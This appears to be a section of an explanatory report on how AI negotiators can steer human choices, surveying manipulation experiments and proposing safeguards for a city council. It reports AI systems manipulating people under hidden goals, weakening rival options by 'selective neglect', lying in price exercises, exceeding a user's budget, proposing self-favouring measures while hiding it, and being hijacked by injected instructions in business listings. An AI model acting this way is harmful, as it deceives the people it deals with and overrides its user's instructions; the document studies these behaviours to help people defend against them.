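Some AI developers now test their models for manipulation before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with a model that had a hidden goal. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

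The model generally influenced people more than the cards did on policy and investment. In the investment test, for example, people who had talked to it were more likely to stake part of a bonus on their chosen strategy. On health, a model told to manipulate people changed more minds than the cards did, but a model without that instruction was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already held. Neither version had a significant effect on what people did about their health.

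In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not, but it was about equally effective either way. A test that only counts manipulative replies could therefore miss a model that persuades effectively with few of them.

For bargaining, a larger gap is that Akbulut and colleagues don't test whether an AI leaves out a good option. They distinguish manipulation from nudging, which changes how choices are arranged, and test for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Google DeepMind (2026) also has an exploratory threshold for models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing beliefs and behaviour in direct interactions. An AI that offered the city contracts A, B and C and described each fairly could pass tests of this kind even if it left out a better contract.

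### Steering without a word

An AI can influence a choice without arguing, as *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed. People repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and after each choice they saw a happy face if they had earned a reward or a sad face if they hadn't. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would give a reward. It was designed to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

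Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate the choices of 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained the program against this network, which gave it far more practice than real players could. When they tested the program on 157 new people, those people chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

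In simulations, the program tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to pick it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. This is close to the salience lever, since the program controlled which consequences people noticed without changing the totals. Like the superhuman negotiator, the program learned to exploit people by practising on a model of them. But the players had no description of the two squares and could learn only from experience, whereas a council can read the contract.

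### Assistants with hidden aims

Language models can steer people's choices through conversation. In Werner, Soraperra and colleagues' *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant subtly favoured one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other product. The steering had a significant effect even on the 61% of participants who noticed it.

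*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could move people towards options that were bad for them. The 233 participants rated four ways of handling an imaginary problem before and after talking to GPT-4o. One option was the best and the other three were harmful. In some groups the assistant secretly earned 100 points for steering people to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and nothing for the best one.

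With this assistant, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial cases, compared with 28% or 36% with a neutral assistant (the paper gives conflicting figures). In emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend, the rates were 42% with this assistant and 13% with the neutral one. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference, so a hidden aim was enough to shift people's choices.

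One of the harmful financial options, familiar from the grid, cost less than the best option at first but required a subscription that eventually took the buyer over budget. However, the experiment did not isolate the effect of this option, and nobody lost money by choosing badly. The best option also stayed visible throughout, and the assistant could change how people judged the options but could not remove any of them.

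### A bookshop that promotes some of its books

The most informative study of how an AI presents options is Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). It separates the effect of the options' order from the effect of the words around them. 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, through either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the results as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

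| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

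The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Putting sponsored books first in the chat had little effect on its own. The result was only slightly above the search page's, and the difference could be due to chance. The chatbot's descriptions had a far larger effect. All five models in the experiment, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, steered people about equally well.

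Salvi and colleagues then examined which tactics were associated with success. Praise for the sponsored books was almost universal, so it couldn't explain why some conversations worked better than others. The strongest predictors were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, which Salvi and colleagues call "selective neglect". This is only an association, because the models chose their own tactics, but it suggests that a proposer can weaken a rival option without removing it. The AI in the grid example could list contract D on page 40, in two dull sentences with a warning about "implementation risk".

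The experiment doesn't show that the readers were worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. When the researchers offered $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of people kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. But that choice measures perceived value, not whether people would have enjoyed another book more. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of people in the groups that met a persuasive chatbot switched from the book to the cash.

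### Options that people don't know to ask for

No experiment described so far removed a good option to benefit the AI's side. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) shows a similar effect occurring by accident. People looked for live events using ordinary filters, a chatbot, or both. Those with only the chatbot took longer, found worse matches and were less satisfied. Those with both did about as well as those with only filters.

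The paper's explanation is that filters show people what exists, while a blank chat box makes them ask for what they think might be available, so the answers reflect their guesses. Nobody designed the chatbot to hide anything. A city that could only question the AI about possible contracts would be in the same position, and its questions would be unlikely to lead to D.

Chatbots also select arguments without being told to. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. A council that leaned towards contract C might hear more about savings than about lock-in, even from an AI with no stake in the result.

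### From a chat to a contract

The people in these experiments mostly thought they were talking to a helper or a fellow debater, whereas a council knows that a counterparty has interests of its own. Knowing this should make the council more careful, but the evidence on warnings isn't encouraging. In the bookshop experiment, a warning and labels cut the choice of sponsored books by less than 6 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and Werner and colleagues' assistant influenced even people who had seen through it. However, a chatbot that sells books is posing as an adviser even when it carries a label. People may discount what an open opponent says much more heavily, but none of these studies put the AI in that role.

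The stakes were also small. A book cost at most $10, and the donations came from a £1 bonus. A council deciding on a thirty-year contract would take more time and pay experts to read it. But readers can judge a novel from its description far better than a council can judge what being locked into a contract will cost in the 2050s, so the council has more reason to rely on whoever describes the options. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

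An AI's influence on opinions can fade with time, which could help or hurt the people negotiating with it. Five to ten months after their contests between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again and found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a council voted half a year after its last conversation with the AI, little of the effect might be left. But a negotiating AI would keep talking to the council, and nobody has measured whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. If the council signed a contract in the first week, its enthusiasm could fade while the contract stayed in force.

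A majority vote can also magnify a small effect on each voter. Suppose each of nine council members is equally likely to vote for or against a contract, and the AI raises each one's chance of voting yes to 60%. If they vote independently, the chance of a majority in favour rises from 50% to 73%. Real members talk to each other, and one who spots a problem can alert the rest, so discussion might undo the effect. The experiments here tested individuals, so they don't show how well a group would resist.

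### Testing agenda control directly

A direct test would need a large set of possible deals, and the researchers would need to know each deal's true value to each side. Participants would represent a city and earn money according to the true value of what they signed, including costs that arrive only in later rounds. They would read contract terms instead of a score sheet, so they could misjudge a deal. The AI would see every possible deal and try to earn as much as possible for its operator. A checker would block false statements, so lies couldn't explain the results.

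The most important step is to vary which contracts are offered separately from how they are described. For half the participants, the AI would choose the three contracts on offer, and for the other half, a program would draw them at random from those acceptable to the operator. Within each half, the descriptions would come from either the AI or a neutral template. Salvi and colleagues aimed for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points in what people chose. Four groups of that size would require 1,600 people, and testing whether the AI's selection and descriptions strengthen each other's effects would require more.

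The main measure would be how far the city ends up from the best deal it could have had, which has two parts:

loss = (best possible deal − best deal on the menu) + (best deal on the menu − deal chosen)

All values here are true values to the city. In the grid example, the two parts are 40 and 5. The experiments by Sabour and colleagues could detect only the second part, because the best option was always on the menu. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) did vary the menu, in a small study with 31 participants. They judged moral dilemmas either with the two original responses or with a compromise and a reframed alternative added.

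The same set-up could test the selection argument. Researchers would let the AI compare ten, a thousand or a million deals before choosing its menu, and vary how far its operator's interests conflict with the city's. If the argument is right, the share of signed deals that are worse for the city than walking away should rise as the AI compares more deals, and rise much more when the conflict is strong than when it is weak. Repeating the test with a skilled human in place of the AI would show how much of the loss is specific to AI.

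Researchers could let other groups amend the contracts, tell them how the AI earns its points, or have them decide together after a discussion. Each participant could also ask for something that isn't on the menu, and the researchers would count how many ask for a deal like D. They would record satisfaction before and after showing people all the deals, since people who never learn about D have no reason to be disappointed with C.

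## What can the human side do to keep control of the options?

A negotiating team can't match the AI's abilities, but it can decide what to write down before it sees the AI's proposals, what to insist on during the talks and what it can undo afterwards. Hardly anyone has tested these measures against an AI, so most of the support for them comes from negotiations between people and from the theory of agenda power.

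### Before the talks

The council should start by writing down its aims and how much each one matters, so that it doesn't give too much weight to whatever is most salient. With a score sheet that gave lock-in its full weight, a council would have picked contract B over C whether or not the decoy, contract E, was on offer. The students who held their own against GPT-5 over a seven-term job offer had a score sheet, but the exercise supplied it, while a council has to work out its own.

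A capable AI might offer the council a measure for judging its options that looks better than the council's own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of AI agents. Some agents with conflicting instructions agreed to settle the conflict by a tournament. In several cases, Inc. Russia reports, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed a measure that looked neutral but favoured itself, and took care not to appear manipulative. A council can refuse to change its measure, but that won't help it score a consequence it never listed, such as the loss of its grid engineers. It should also keep its scoring sheet private, because in the theory of veto bargaining a proposer concedes less when it knows what the other side wants.

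The next step is to value the fallback and improve it, since a better fallback reduces how much a proposer can take. For the grid, this could mean getting a quote from another operator or estimating the cost of a city-run service. A council that has valued its current arrangement without time pressure is also less likely to undervalue it when the AI describes the grid as crumbling. The AI's operator could still make the fallback actually worse, for example by hiring the region's engineers, so the council has to have its own staff keep checking the valuation.

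The team should also draw up its own list of options before it reads the AI's drafts. Thirty people working separately would have a 45% chance of finding something like contract D, up from 18% for the ten in the earlier example. Listing the choices involved in any contract may be more reliable. Three kinds of ownership, three contract lengths and two possible employers for the engineers give 18 types of deal, and the council can ask for a price on each without having to think up the deals itself. The AI may still know of a better version within a type, but it can't count on the council overlooking the whole type.

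Finally, the council can decide which subjects are not for trade. This limits overload and stops a proposer from gaining power by bringing in an extra issue, which Ali and colleagues showed a setter can do. However, the council gives up some good trades, and the AI may still get what it wants through a permitted subject. For example, if the council refuses to sell control of the grid's software, the AI could propose a maintenance schedule that makes it impractical for anyone else to run it. A rule about results, such as "another operator must be able to take over within six months", is harder to evade.

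### During the talks

Writing the first draft keeps the AI from anchoring the talks with its own, and between people the side that moves first usually does better. Public bodies that buy by tender already do this when they publish a specification for bidders to answer. For the grid, the council should draft the form of the deal and leave the price open. It knows whether it wants to own the grid, but it doesn't know what running one costs the operator and could easily offer too high a fee. If the AI names a price first, the council can apply Galinsky and Mussweiler's remedy by thinking about the operator's alternatives before it replies. Drafting first does reveal the council's priorities, and an AI could readily accept the draft and then win back what it conceded through long technical appendices.

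The right to amend contracts limits the AI's control over the menu of options, but only if the city knows what amendments to write. The list of 18 types would help with that. The AI could respond by saying that each contract is a package that won't work if anyone changes a clause, and sometimes that would be true.

A council that decides by majority also needs a final vote between the winning proposal and the present arrangement. This rule would have stopped the AI from leading the three members from *x* to *y*. Both *y* and *b* would lose to *x*, because *a* is the only policy that a majority prefers to *x*. The rule fails if the city can no longer go back to *x* by the time of the vote.

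The council should also ask whether there is a contract that the operator would sign and that is better for the council than these three. An AI that may not lie couldn't answer without mentioning D, which gives the operator 40. If the council doesn't ask, it can't infer anything from the AI's silence, but it would have reason to be suspicious if the AI refused to answer a direct question, as in Milgrom's theory of disclosure. This has not been tested in an experiment with a negotiating AI.

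The AI's side could get around the question in at least two ways. The operator could decide in advance to refuse any contract worth less than 80 to it, so that the AI could truthfully say no. Or the AI could send ten thousand contracts, including D, and describe D in two dull sentences. The city could score such a list with its own software, which would also keep the score sheet from the AI.

In the contests with human experts, the AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded months later, so a pause of several months with no contact between the council and the AI should let some enthusiasm fade before the vote. But delay also favours the more patient side, which here is probably the AI. The council should fix the length of the pause before the talks begin and make sure its present contract won't run out in the meantime. Announcing the pause in advance also removes the pressure created by a discount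 for signing by Friday.

### After signing

A council that refused every deal it couldn't fully assess would miss many good ones, so it needs contracts it can recover from if it misjudges them. Short terms help only if the city can leave. In the earlier series of three contracts, the city lost 18 in total because it had let its engineers go. If it had paid 2 per term to keep a small crew that could take over, each contract would have been worth 2 instead of 4, but the fallback would have stayed at 0. The city would then have gained 6 over the fifteen years.

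Regular reviews catch harms that appear gradually, provided the figures don't all come from the operator. They are poor at catching a harm that appears only when the contract ends, such as the city having nobody left who can judge the next one. The city could test for this by having its own staff run part of the grid for a week each year.

Compensation changes what the AI has an incentive to mention. In the example based on Tirole's model, the operator gained by keeping quiet about a missing clause. If the contract instead made the operator fix any such flaw at its own expense, keeping quiet would cost it the $8 million needed to add the clause later, and speaking up would cost nothing. An operator that didn't know of a flaw would face a 25% chance of paying the $8 million, so it would want a price about $2 million higher. The city would not have to prove what the AI knew, which could be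 very hard.

The contract would have to say what counts as a flaw. It could list every expected cost with an amount, and make the operator pay for anything beyond the list. Without amounts, the AI could protect its operator by listing every conceivable cost. A bigger problem is that an operator will care less about compensation due in 25 years, and not at all if it expects to have closed down by then. The city could ask for a deposit with a third party, but honest operators would have to finance one too.

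### Bringing an AI of one's own

All of this would be easier with an AI on the human side. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of providing one. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately valued the colours differently. Players took turns proposing a swap that the others could accept or refuse, with nine turns in a game. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help: an adviser that recommended moves, a coach that commented on the move a player had planned, and a delegate that made the move itself, which the player couldn't veto. Gemini-2.5-Flash powered all three, and players could choose not to use it on any turn.

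In an earlier study, groups without AI captured 53.7% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the coach 2.6 and the adviser 0.6. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help. But 44% of players said they would choose the adviser next time, and 19% said they would choose the delegate.

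The adviser ran on the same model as the delegate, so its ideas were probably lost when players skipped or edited its suggestions. Players used it for 55% of their offers and 29% of their replies, and they sent its suggested offers unchanged only 71% of the time. The delegate proposed larger and more lopsided swaps of the kind people tended to edit out. This is awkward for a council, which mostly has to reply to proposals and would want to keep the final say.

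In the delegate games, players who never used the AI to make an offer did at least as well as those who used it that way, apparently because they received better offers. But everyone had access to the same model and knew exactly what each chip was worth. The study therefore shows how people use an AI, but it doesn't test whether an AI protects them from a stronger opponent that can exploit their mistakes.

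*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI agents choose when they act alone. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, agents bought meals and building work for up to 100 invented customers from 300 invented businesses. Given the three businesses that best matched a request, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from three results to 100 cut the customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

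The agents also accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never took the third. This does no harm when the offers are equally good, but an adviser with this habit would favour whatever the other side's AI sent first. The order of names in a list of search results made little difference to the leading models. A city could therefore hold back every bid until the deadline and then show them all to its adviser at once.

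The other side can attack an adviser through the documents it reads. Some of the simulated businesses added fake awards to their descriptions, or text that posed as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that cheated. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. But a far more capable counterparty would also write better attacks, and a 300-page contract would give it many places to put them.

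The toy model of the selection argument shows how good an adviser has to be. A hostile AI searches a million deals for the worst one that looks acceptable. Without an adviser, the city loses 3.0 on that deal. Now suppose the city signs only if its adviser also judges the deal better than walking away.

| Adviser's errors | Chance of approving a deal that costs 3 and fools the council | Worst deal past both, if the AI can predict the adviser |
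|---|---|---|
| The same as the council's | 100% | −3.0 |
| Independent, three times as large | 16% | −2.7 |
| Independent, the same size | 0.1% | −2.2 |
| Independent, half as large | Almost zero | −1.5 |

An adviser that overlooks the same things as the council adds nothing, however capable it is otherwise. A weak adviser that overlooks different things stops most bad deals, but it makes so many mistakes that it would also reject 37% of deals truly worth 1 to the city. An adviser as accurate as the council would reject 16% of them.

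The last column matters most against a superhuman negotiator. If the AI can predict the adviser's verdicts, it will look for deals that fool both the adviser and the council. This would be easy if the city used a model that anyone can rent, because the AI could test every draft on a copy first. The city should keep its choice of adviser secret, avoid the model the operator uses, and not explain its rejections to the AI. Even so, models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes. An experienced grid engineer may catch fewer flaws overall but more of those that every model misses.

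### Who gets the better AI

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of negotiations between AI agents of differing ability. In retail negotiations, buyers with the weaker agent tended to pay about 2% more than they would have in an equal match, while sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. The two figures can reflect similar price changes, since a shop that makes $14 on a $100 item loses a seventh of its profit if the price drops by $2. One agent also ignored its user's $500 budget for a phone and agreed to pay $900 because that was a discount from $1,000.

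In Anthropic's office market, likewise, the average price was $24.18 when its stronger model sold to its weaker one and $18.63 when the stronger model was on both sides, though the goods weren't identical. Most people with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage, so a council can't judge whether its AI adviser is good enough by how satisfied it feels. It could instead have the adviser negotiate test contracts whose true values the city already knows.

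In *Game Over*, law professor Eidenmüller (2024) argues that such inequality will be normal. He compares the result to a chess endgame in which the loser may choose how to be checkmated. If AI told both sides everything about each other's interests and alternatives, they might quickly split the gains equally. But he expects large companies to have better tools, because they have more data and can spread the cost over thousands of deals. They would know how far to push, offer the other side slightly more than its BATNA and keep the rest. Even if both sides had full information, large companies could use their resources to improve their own alternatives and worsen the other side's.

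His main example is Walmart, which in 2022 used a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. The chatbot offered suppliers a fixed menu of terms. They could, for instance, give a discount or wait longer for payment in return for 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it dealt with and saved Walmart 1.5% on average.

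This looks much milder than checkmate. More than a third of the suppliers didn't agree, the savings were small, and the suppliers who signed got protection they hadn't had before. Walmart also used the menu partly to find out what its suppliers wanted, and a better-informed AI would have less need to offer a choice. Still, Eidenmüller is probably right that market position matters as much as cleverness. A weaker adviser may be good enough for a city that can choose among three operators, but even an excellent adviser can do little to improve the city's fallback if there is only one operator.

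### What the law requires

A city that signs a bad contract may struggle to get a court to undo it, mainly because the other side may have had no duty to share what it knew. The law varies between countries, but in the American case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant had learned before the public did that the War of 1812 was over. He bought a large amount of tobacco without mentioning the news, and its price soon rose by 30% to 50%. The Supreme Court held that he had no duty to volunteer what he knew, so long as he did nothing to mislead the seller.

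On that principle, the AI need not mention contract D. Later law has added exceptions for half-truths, for relationships of trust, and for some cases where one party knows the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal. A summary that praised the savings and omitted the lock-in might count as a half-truth. Legislators can also require specific disclosures, as they do when they make lenders state a loan's yearly cost. They could likewise require every long public contract to state on its first page what leaving would cost in each year. That rule would work well for lock-in, but not for harms the legislators hadn't thought of.

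Courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a store sold goods on credit under a clause that let it take back everything a customer had bought if she missed a payment on the latest item. The federal appeals court in Washington described unconscionability as a lack of meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. A council with lawyers, three contracts to choose from and the right to refuse them all would struggle to show that it lacked a meaningful choice, and Contract C leaves it better off than before.

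Undue influence fits slightly better, because it concerns persuasion that overcomes someone's judgement. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a Californian teacher resigned after two school officials came to his home when he had gone about 40 hours without sleep. The court let him argue that they had pressured him unfairly. It listed warning signs such as an unusual time or place, several persuaders against one person, and insistence that there was no time to consult a lawyer. A superhuman negotiator need not do any of this, because none of its methods depends on pressure. It could be patient, meet the council in public and urge it to take legal advice.

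The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion. It is much less clear that choosing which three contracts to offer counts as manipulative, since every seller does something similar.

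### What developers ask of their models

The company that trains a model can set stricter rules than the law does. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Claude should not use selective framing to create false impressions, even if each statement is true. It should share relevant information by default, but a business's legitimate reasons can outweigh this. An AI that followed these rules could hardly place the lock-in clause where it expected the council to underrate the clause, but it could probably still leave out contract D.

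Writing such a rule is easier than getting a model to follow it. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly before this constitution, often lied in PieArena's price exercises.

Anthropic is still working out the rules for AI agents that negotiate. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (October 2026) reports that the company has consulted law firms on how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* adds that Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how it should judge other agents' reliability without growing ever more suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

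An agent that considers the other side may do almost as well for its user as a ruthless one. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish account of the same consultation, gives figures from Anthropic's book-trading experiment with 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also try to get everyone a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Anthropic's cheapest model with its powerful Opus model helped about six times as much. A developer could therefore require some decency without losing many customers, at least when the stakes are as low as a book, but the operator of a power grid would have more to gain from ruthlessness.

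Anthropic's researchers also suggest that agents may need certification, as stockbrokers do, with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. That would protect the operator more than the city. Anthropic has also considered giving agents a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. This could help the city directly, because the operator could show it the rules without revealing its reservation price. The council could then insist on dealing only with an agent whose rules require it to answer questions about omitted contracts. But the signature would prove only what the AI was told to do, and the rules would not bind an AI that had escaped its developer's control or was bargaining for ends of its own.
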